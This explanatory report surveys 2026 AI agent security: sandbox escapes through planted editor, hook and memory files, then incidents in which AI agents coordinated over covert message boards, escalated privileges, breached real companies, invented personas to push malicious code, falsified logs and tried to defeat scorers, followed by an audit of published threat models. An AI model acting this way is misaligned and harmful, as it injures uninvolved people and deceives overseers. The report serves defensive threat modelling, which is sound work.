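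A code editor constantly reads project files to find out how to build, test and display the project. Many of the programs that do this run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. An injected agent can write a file that the sandbox allows, and one of these programs later loads it as settings or runs it. The attacker's command then runs on the host, although the agent never left its sandbox.

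| Product | Assumption that failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in Claude Code's format are ordinary project data | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of Python is safe for an editor extension to run | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git, the version-control program, keeps its settings only in a folder called `.git` | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
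| Codex | A Git command with a harmless name is harmless | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Antigravity | A blocklist covers every project file that can start a command | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | A blocklist covers every dangerous feature of macOS | Google lowered the severity |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Confining the agent's own process confines everything it can cause | Three different responses |

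Official records confirm some of the details. *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the hook flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10. *CVE-2026-73217*, from the US vulnerability database NVD, records the Python flaw and its fix.

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later use. Four of the seven findings fit that description exactly (three of the Cursor findings and the Antigravity finding about project files). In the Codex finding, the agent chose the arguments of an approved command. In the finding shared by three products, it sent requests to Docker Desktop, a program that runs containers and has wide access to the host. The pattern still largely holds if "write" includes arguments and requests. The macOS finding is a more conventional sandbox gap.

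Pillar sells software that watches for these handoffs between agents and trusted programs, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. The published demonstrations mostly gave the agent its hostile instructions directly, though the researchers argue that the same text would work from a project's README file. The findings therefore show what an injected model can do, but they don't measure how often an injection succeeds.

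### How the vendors responded

The detailed account in Lisichkin (2026), *One Docker socket to rule them all*, shows that only Cursor fixed the Docker flaw. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational. The Gemini CLI team replied that the documentation already explained the risk. However, Pillar's own summary marks the flaw as fixed, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products.

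OpenAI reasoned that Codex's current permissions block the connection to Docker unless the user explicitly allows it. If that is correct, OpenAI's position is fairly sound, because the user has to take a deliberate step. The Gemini CLI team's answer, a warning, is weaker because it protects only the people who read it.

If the Docker flaw counts once for each product, there were nine flaws. Cursor fixed all four of its own, and OpenAI fixed one of two. Google appears to have fixed none of its three, although CyberScoop reports that it patched a separate flaw Pillar found in Antigravity.

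Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity findings because an attacker would need to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing an injection. The attack through project files also doesn't run until the user reopens the project. These conditions make an attack less likely on any given day, but they offer little protection over months because developers often work with other people's repositories and reopen projects.

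### Agent output as untrusted input

Antigravity already blocked its agent from writing to several sensitive settings files, but the blocklist missed one. Lisichkin (2026) points out in *A time bomb in .vscode* that adding that file would fix the reported flaw but not the next one. An allowlist of files the agent may write would be safer, but it would interrupt real work and would still restrict only what the agent writes. Lisichkin thinks the editor should stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote.

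Cursor's history supports this view. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records an escape through Git's settings, which Cursor fixed in version 2.5, and describes the attacker as "a malicious agent". Cursor then had to release another fix, in version 3.0.0, for the route through Git folders with other names. Blocking names would not have fixed the Python flaw either. Lisichkin's *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (2026) reports that the editor extension recognises a copy of Python by its contents, so an attacker can call the folder anything.

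The corrected line for all these products is a general rule:

- Whatever an agent can write is untrusted input to whatever reads it.

A team writing a threat model has to trace each thing the agent writes to every program that reads it. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, suggests asking whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust the file enough to execute it. For hooks, Cohen proposes a dedicated approval that shows the command and the file it came from or, better, running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's own commands. The second option avoids adding to approval fatigue with more prompts.

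Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. On a single machine, this would help an editor decide which files to trust, but the record could easily be lost when the agent uploads a branch and a colleague downloads it.

The list of readers also needs updating as products gain features. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports a newer class of flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools.

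### Memory files and sub-agents

Another model that reads the text may follow it as an instruction. An agent's memory is the simplest example, since an injection saved there loads again in later sessions. Anthropic warns that the same can happen with standing instruction files and the saved state of scheduled agents. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that in Cowork, a hostile instruction can run every night if it creates a scheduled task.

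*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight unnamed coding agents. All eight kept *rule files* in the project folder, containing standing instructions that go to the model with every request. Anyone who could change the folder could therefore instruct the model, and seven of the eight agents gave the user no notice. By combining such weaknesses with others, the researchers ran commands of their choice on five agents and stole data through four, without the user's approval.

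Three of the agents had a memory feature. Two stored the memory outside the project folder, which protected it from an attacker who controlled only the folder. But an injected agent could still save a hostile note through the memory feature itself.

Anthropic expects classifiers that check an agent's context at the start of a session to become more common. These will miss some injections, so the harness should also record which run wrote each memory and what that run had read. After an attack, the team could then remove every memory that the hostile text might have influenced.

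- A memory is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy content that the run had read when it wrote the memory.

A *sub-agent*, a helper that handles part of the main agent's task, can improve security by reading a hostile web page and returning only the necessary facts, so the main agent never sees the page. But if the harness trusts the sub-agent's report more than a web page, an injection copied into the report can reach the main agent with more authority than it had on the page.

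The form of a sub-agent's report strongly affects what an attacker can do through it. Suppose a sub-agent looks up the latest version of a library and the harness accepts only a version number. A hostile page could make the number wrong, but it couldn't use the number to tell the main agent to upload a file, as it could with a written summary.

- A sub-agent's report is no more trustworthy than what the sub-agent read. Where possible, the harness accepts only a fixed format and checks it.

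### What the bug-fixing agent writes

The invented company has already moved its builds to disposable machines. However, its trust register covers the approving developer's judgement but not their laptop. If the developer opens a branch in an editor that automatically runs commands from the project settings, unapproved code runs on the laptop. This breaks the guarantee that unapproved code runs only in the sandbox or on a build machine, even if the developer then rejects the change.

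| What the agent writes | What reads it | Line to add to the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor settings and hooks in a branch | The approving developer's editor | Developers read unapproved branches on the repository's website or open them on a disposable machine |
| The description of a change | The developer, and any model that summarises changes | A summarising model has no tools, and developers treat its summary as the agent's own account |
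| Notes and rule files in the repository | Later runs | Runs load these files only from the main code, after a developer has approved them |
| Text in the logs | Staff on call, and any model that monitors runs | A monitoring model can raise an alarm but cannot dismiss one |

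## Models that attacked real systems with no outside attacker: the 2026 incidents

In a series of incidents in 2026, models working on security exercises broke into real systems, or tried to, whose owners had no part in the exercises. Unlike in the attacks on Claude Code, Cursor and similar products, no outsider supplied the harmful goal. The incidents are the best evidence so far of how a misaligned model behaves.

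### What OpenAI wanted its controls to stop

The largest incident began in OpenAI's research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent ran in its own container, with tools such as a shell and a browser. Agents got software libraries from an internal package service, so that no container had to contact a public site directly. For some tasks, agents could also read web pages through a cache with centrally set rules.

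OpenAI says it had considered the risks of uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and network activity that nobody could trace. These are sensible concerns about a program that might reach the internet, but they don't include the attacks that followed.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The first signs appeared on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried to make the package service fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

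Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the service asking for one. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the service, partly using what they had read on the board.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
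|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Used an unknown flaw to turn their ordinary credential into an administrator's | – |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alarm to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Found the agents' administrator account, rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared credential |
| 7 July | – | Resumed its cyber evaluations |
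| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | – |
| 9 July | Took control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | Its network controls blocked the direct way out, so an agent went through the package service |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board | – |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers and copied four private code repositories | – |
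| 17 July | – | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, having read of its break-in |
| 19 July | Became administrators of an OpenAI cloud cluster and read 956 stored secrets | Responded to an alarm and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | – | Recognised stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told the company |

At Hugging Face, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters.

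### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had treated the package service as a safe route out of the environment. After the outage in July, it blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make, but agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. They found several previously unknown flaws in this one product over the summer, which suggests that fixing flaws one at a time would not have secured it. OpenAI eventually removed the service from the environment. A threat model should count any service that the agent can reach and that can itself reach the internet as part of the egress boundary, and should assume the agent will attack it.

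OpenAI also could not rely on separate runs staying separate. Agents used folder names as a new message board. An agent created a folder whose name was the message, and other agents listed the folders to read it. This required only the permissions an agent needed to install packages, not a stolen password. Shutting down the first model would not have stopped later agents from using what its agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again.

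Before July, many workloads shared one credential for the package service. It looked harmless because it was meant for installing libraries, but it also let them write files, which made the first message board possible. It was also the starting point for obtaining the administrator's credential in June. Sharing it probably made activity harder to trace to one agent, although traceability was one of OpenAI's aims for its controls.

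The least technical assumption was that an alarm would lead to a halt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Staff found the message board in both May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood its significance in early July. Each signal had an innocent explanation because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

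The response was slow even when staff took an alarm seriously. On 19 July, the alarm came at 12:03, the agents were reading stored secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but reading them is close to the attack on the monitor that many threat models rule out by assumption.

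### OpenAI's conclusions for threat models

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI's main conclusion is that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by human attention and coordination. Agents can carry discoveries from one task to the next and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

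OpenAI draws three lessons from this. First, each security objective needs several independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, and defenders should not treat any single control as fully robust. Second, defenders should expect models to find unknown flaws and to attack the controls themselves. Third, a guarantee that held at launch needs constant retesting, preferably by friendly agents that try to break it, because the environment changes from week to week.

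These lessons are sound, but much of the discussion concerns criminals who may soon run such groups of agents on purpose. That threat is real, and it is more comfortable for a developer to write about than the threat from its own model. The changes OpenAI made to its own environment are a better guide to treating one's own model as the attacker.

On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI then required every research workload of this kind to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all their outbound access. It locked away the research model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. Its longer-term policy bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster enforce this separately, and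 OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits.

OpenAI's new rule for alarms may matter as much as its new containment measures. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying in a model's reasoning or actions. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since these agents reasoned openly about cheating, but detecting an incident that is already known is easier than detecting a new one.

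### What the agents were after

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

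Impossible tasks again seem to have led to the incident. Some of the bugs that ExploitGym assigns can't be exploited. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to end up on the board.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They had worked out how the benchmark generated its secret flags and could have submitted one for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would use their transcripts to determine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent the next several days trying to defeat it, and the Hugging Face attack grew out of that work.

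OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. If so, a threat model should list as assets both the answer keys and information about whatever judges the model's work, which in a company could mean the test suite, the monitor or the reviewer. The case also shows that a safeguard that doesn't exist but that the model believes in can make matters worse, because it gives the model something to attack without stopping anything.

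The agents cooperated in fairly elaborate ways. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One long-running agent became a coordinator, and when the investigators sampled 30 agents at random, they found that 9 had taken on work that came directly or indirectly from it. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid damaging each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. This coordination did not always work well. For example, one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

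In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent also falsified its own log, making it show one command while a different one ran. All the cases that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But the invented company's trust register assumes that an agent can add log entries and not delete them, which doesn't help if the agent can falsify an entry before the harness records it. The harness should keep its own log, outside the sandbox, of what it sent and received, because the sandbox's record of a command may be false.

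According to the transcripts, the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, and joined in because they thought it would help the group. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

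The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the summaries of motive, though the quoted reasoning is often hard to interpret differently from those summaries.

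The investigators also found that most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Nobody has explained why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. No OpenAI control had detected the attack by the time it ended.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In July it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents across six runs, according to Forkast. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. In all four, the prompt described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left the connection open.

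Anthropic describes what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It did this in four separate runs.
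- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it had been unable to abort its task.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is a lower bound on how often a model would attack if it had the chance. The search could miss cases, and it had already missed some of the transcripts. But a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, so missed incidents probably aren't the main problem with this estimate.

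The denominator is larger because it includes every run in which the model might have had internet access, whether or not it did, and whether or not it could solve the exercise as intended. It also pools different models. Anthropic later simulated an exercise with no solution inside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The low rate is useful only for estimating how often the circumstances and the behaviour coincided in Anthropic's past tests. The higher rates from the simulation are a better guide to how often a model will act this way once the circumstances arise.

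In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When investigators showed Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the surrounding context, it was much more likely to recognise that a system was real than it had been during the run. During the run, it had also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the target was real. Making the environment look more real changed what Mythos 5 wrote about possible harm but had little effect on its actions until the evidence became unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, because hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

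### The UK test

The UK AI Security Institute had incidents involving the same model in July, in a test that it had deliberately connected to the internet so that agents could download tools. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

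In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the change. Mythos 5 had worked alone and hidden nothing in Anthropic's incident, but here it tried to hide what it had done, and one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. A profile of a misaligned model based only on Anthropic's four incidents would have left out both behaviours.

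None of the agents tried to escape the sandbox. The institute noticed the activity because one agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of that alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its scope. That explains part of the behaviour, but in other runs agents did the same things even though they had the instructions they needed.

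In October, the institute published the results of replaying the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

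Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training improved them or they noticed they were being evaluated. A company can't count on the improvement until somebody settles this.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it thinks the test is simulated. The same rule would suit teams that triage bug reports. An agent's belief that it was in a test may help explain an incident, but it should not lower the severity or close the report.

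Meta and Google have confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Boundaries that broke and boundaries that were never there

In most of these incidents, no boundary contained the model, though people often describe them all as escapes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's own incidents, where a misconfiguration provided internet access, from the UK test, where the institute provided it on purpose. In OpenAI's case, agents broke one boundary, while another had never existed.

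| Case | What the designers relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access | The package service would fetch only libraries | Agents broke through it, using unknown flaws |
| OpenAI: message board | Separate runs could not communicate | No boundary existed, because every run could write to the same service |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The exercise had no internet connection | No boundary existed, because of a configuration mistake |
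| UK test | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | No technical boundary existed; the institute relied on the models' training |

Strengthening a boundary that a model has broken is expensive and never quite finished, but finding a missing boundary is much easier. A tester can start a run, try to open an outside connection from inside it, and see whether it works. That check would probably have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests before any model did. It would not have revealed OpenAI's message board. To find that, a tester would have had to leave a file in one run and look for it in another.

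The prompt is a poor place to record either kind. Telling Claude that it had no internet access didn't remove the access, and it gave the model a reason to dismiss evidence to the contrary. A statement in the prompt belongs in the threat model only if some component enforces it.

### Whether misconfigured tests count

Willison found the UK result unsurprising because the institute had left internet access on and turned the filters off. The same objection applies to most of these cases. The testers told models to hack something, removed the safeguards that customers get, let the models work for many hours, and sometimes gave them a task with no solution. On this view, the incidents show that laboratories run careless tests, but they provide little evidence about products.

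The developers have some evidence for this. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models became over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. Codex also has a second model that reviews risky commands, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Anthropic says that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Both companies tested their safeguards after they knew what to look for, and both have an interest in reassuring customers, but a hundredfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

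Some risk would still remain. If a hundredth of the 1,200 agents had behaved as they did, there would have been about 12, which might have been too few for the group to form. But a single agent found both the leaked Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

A better reply to the objection is that the trouble at OpenAI started with ordinary tasks rather than hacking. The agents that first attacked the package service and posted the first note were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely later. These agents also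 lacked the safeguards of a finished product, but customers assign tasks like these every day, and filters that look for cyberattack requests would have found nothing in the prompts.

Configuration mistakes also happen outside tests. Companies that deploy agents leave connections open and share passwords, and they have fewer security staff than OpenAI. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A product should meet the same standard, since OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

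The objection is right that the test frequencies, 80 percent and 9 runs in 43, don't belong in a threat model for an office assistant. But the model's skill does carry over, since the safeguards conceal it without removing it. So do the circumstances that brought it out: a task that can't be done as specified, a long run, and a service that other runs can write to. UK AISI also warns about agents in internal research and other privileged settings. A company that runs its own agents without the vendor's safeguards, perhaps because they interrupt work, is operating in conditions much closer to the test's than to the product's.

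### An impossible bug report

Suppose the bug-fixing agent gets a report that refers to a crash file on a customer's private drive. The sandbox can't reach the drive, so the agent is in roughly the position of OpenAI's spreadsheet agent in May. The company's threat model already covers a misaligned model, but the design gives the agent no acceptable way to fail.

The harness should give the agent a tool call for reporting that the task is impossible, stating what is missing and ending the run. Developers should treat its use as a normal result, because a team that measures the agent only by bugs fixed will end up with instructions and settings that favor persistence. A fixed limit on run length would also help, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

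Before each run, the harness can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and write a file to the package mirror. If either attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start. The mirror is supposed to be read-only by now, but OpenAI's experience suggests this is worth checking.

The runs still share the repository, where one agent could leave a note in a branch for another. The harness should copy only the main code into each sandbox and block access to other runs' branches. A developer can relay anything useful between runs.

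The company also needs to write a rule for its on-call staff before the first alarm. Whoever answers an alarm must pause the run at once and may restart it only after finding a harmless cause in records the agent could not have written, which excludes the agent's own explanation of what it was doing.

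## Whether published threat models match demonstrated capabilities

By the autumn of 2026, models and the people who attack them had publicly demonstrated at least eight abilities that a threat model for agents should address. Many published threat models predate some of these demonstrations, so comparing the two shows which dangers the writers foresaw and which they ruled out or missed.

### How to repeat the audit

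The audit covers nine documents. Five come from organisations that build agents or advise on them: Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude, OpenAI's technical report, Apache Magpie's threat model, the Frontier Model Forum's brief and OWASP's cheat sheet. The other four are research papers on Omega (Bodea and colleagues), FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues), PARALLAX (Fokou) and a solver-based monitor (Wu and colleagues). OpenAI's report gets two rows, one for the risks that the company's controls addressed before July 2026 and one for the risks they address now.

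For each document, the auditor:

1. writes down its date and the date on which each ability became public;
2. reads the threat model and the design built on it if the document is a paper, and the main text if it is anything else;
3. finds the sentence that decides each cell and copies a few words from it;
4. gives the cell one of four marks.

"Covered" means the paper includes the ability among those an attacker may have, clearly enough that a tester who had read nothing else would think to try it. "Assumed impossible" means the paper states that the attacker can't do it, or that the part the attacker would have to break works. "Non-goal" means the paper leaves the problem to someone else or excludes it. The last mark is "not mentioned".

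Three of the columns need an extra rule. An attacker who adapts will eventually succeed with an injection, so a document covers adaptive injection only if its defences are meant to limit the damage after that happens. Cooperation means that runs the designers wanted to keep separate work together, so a warning that an agent may pass an injection to its own helper doesn't count. Pressure on reviewers means that the agent tries to influence a human reviewer, and reviewer fatigue alone doesn't count.

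| Ability | What somebody has shown | First public |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive injection | An attacker who learns from failures takes control of a well-defended model | Late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Planted files | Trusted software runs or obeys a file that an attacker or an agent left for it | 2025 (rule files); July 2026 (code editors) |
| Approved services | Data leaves through an address on the allowlist | October 2025 (Claude Code) |
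| New isolation flaws | A model finds an unknown flaw in the software that confines it | July 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Cooperation | Separate runs find a channel and work together | August 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Lasting footholds | Access or instructions survive the end of a run | February 2026 (OpenClaw) |
| Disbelief | A model attacks a real target while arguing that it is simulated | July 2026 (Anthropic) |
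| Pressure on reviewers | A model invents people to push its change through | By October 2026 (UK test) |

The date for footholds, 9 February, is that of MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw. A single prompt injection led the agent to run a script that added instructions to its future system prompts (the standing text a model receives at the start of a session). The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

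Publication can lag months behind the event. According to OpenAI's records, an agent wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, but outsiders didn't learn the details until August.

### The marks

| Document | Adaptive injection | Planted files | Approved services | New isolation flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodea and colleagues, December 2025 | Covered: "vulnerabilities intrinsic to model behavior" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Assumed impossible: hardware "functions correctly" |
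| Palumbo and colleagues, February 2026, since revised | Covered: "may behave adversarially" | Not mentioned | Covered: "sensitive information to an external recipient" | Non-goal: "we exclude policies" |
| Fokou, April 2026 | Covered: "fully untrusted" | Covered: "poisoned instructions to configuration files" | Covered: "a network-accessible location" | Assumed impossible: "direct code execution on the host" |
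| Wu and colleagues, May 2026 | Covered: "fully penetrated" | Assumed impossible: "without its actions being strictly serialized" | Not mentioned | Assumed impossible: "physical and memory integrity" |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Covered: "100 adaptive attempts" | Covered: "would execute automatically" | Covered: "a capability grant" | Covered: "survive the agent achieving root-level access" |
| Frontier Model Forum, undated, before July 2026 | Covered: "should not rely on detection alone" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
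| OWASP, undated, before July 2026 | Covered: "untrusted input" | Covered: "executes automatically" | Covered: "pass sensitive data" | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, controls before July 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, controls in August 2026 | Not mentioned | Covered: "poisoned a trusted image reference" | Covered: "direct or transitive Internet access" | Covered: "find novel vulnerabilities" |
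| Apache Magpie, November 2026 | Covered: "can produce any command text" | Covered: "cannot write" | Non-goal: "can still carry data out" | Non-goal: "the harness vendor's" |

| Document | Cooperation | Lasting footholds | Disbelief | Pressure on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodea and colleagues | Not mentioned | Non-goal: "subsequent compromise" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
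| Fokou | Assumed impossible: "except through the orchestrator" | Covered: "activate in future sessions" | Not mentioned | Non-goal: "Social engineering of the user" |
| Wu and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered: "hallucinating the dialogue and operational context" | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Covered: "reloaded each time the agent starts" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
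| Frontier Model Forum | Not mentioned | Covered: "Memory poisoning" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OWASP | Not mentioned | Covered: "persistence mechanism" | Not mentioned | Covered: "mislead reviewers" |
| OpenAI, before July | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, August | Covered: "cross-run coordination" | Covered: "persist across tasks" | Not mentioned | Covered: "attempts to thwart human reviewers" |
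| Apache Magpie | Not mentioned | Covered: "agent-written or renamed-into-place policy" | Not mentioned | Non-goal: "review of every agent-authored change" |

Of the 80 cells, 30 are covered, 6 are non-goals, 5 rest on an assumption that the attacker can't do it, and 39 are blank.

### What the writers could have known

Eight of the ten rows describe the position before July 2026. By then, injection, planted files, leaks through approved services and lasting footholds were all public, at least in an early form. (Omega's paper slightly predates the February date for footholds.) The eight rows cover 18 of the 32 cells for these four abilities, and 3 of the 32 cells for the four abilities that became public later.

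The documents mostly describe attacks that somebody had already carried out. It would be harsh to blame a paper from December 2025 for missing a message board that agents built in May, but the purpose of a threat model is to anticipate new threats, and a few writers did. Wu and colleagues allowed for a model that misrepresents its own situation to get past monitors, which is close to what happened when Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitors that read it. OWASP warned about invisible characters in an agent's output that can mislead the person reviewing it.

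Anthropic had more evidence to work from than most. Its account from May already mentions Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. It also describes how Claude Cowork's outer layers would hold if the agent took full control of the virtual machine's kernel, so it deserves credit for considering isolation flaws. It calls the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp "dependable", which is a fair summary of their record, but a customer can't tell from that what would happen if one of them failed.

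The same account was less accurate in predicting which models would fail to believe that a target was real. Anthropic wrote that more capable models make fewer mistakes, such as misreading a situation, and find more unexpected routes. Two months later, it disclosed that one of its most capable models had explained away evidence that its target was real.

OpenAI's blank row looks the worst but is also the least reliable. It rests on one sentence, written after the event, which says that the risks the controls were meant to address "included" the ones it lists, so there may have been others. However, OpenAI knew about the message board weeks before anyone outside did, so it had less excuse than the other writers for leaving cooperation out.

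Judged by what is known now, OpenAI's August row is the best in the table, with six cells covered. OpenAI says its new architecture accounts for an attacker taking over a workload, service or whole machine through an unknown flaw. Unauthorised coordination between runs is now one of the triggers for escalating an alarm. The planted-file cell refers to an episode on 9 July, when an agent tricked the package service into storing a hostile container image under a trusted name. Any evaluation that requested the trusted image could then have run the agent's code, although OpenAI found no sign that one did.

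Magpie covers only three of the eight abilities, but it lists three more as non-goals, leaving two unaddressed. Listing an ability as a non-goal is much more useful than omitting it, because a maintainer who reads that data can still leave through an approved host can respond, for example by removing secrets from the project folder.

The failure to cover cooperation between runs is harder to excuse in Magpie's case, because the November revision came about three months after OpenAI's report. Apache Magpie records that several sessions may share one machine and one personal Git directory. One run could leave a note for another there, but Magpie lists this only as a fact about the environment, and no persona uses it. The danger is probably small while a maintainer watches each session and approves what it does, but it would grow if projects started to run many sessions unattended.

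### The Frontier Model Forum and OWASP

These two documents reach a wider audience than a research paper, and many teams will start from them.

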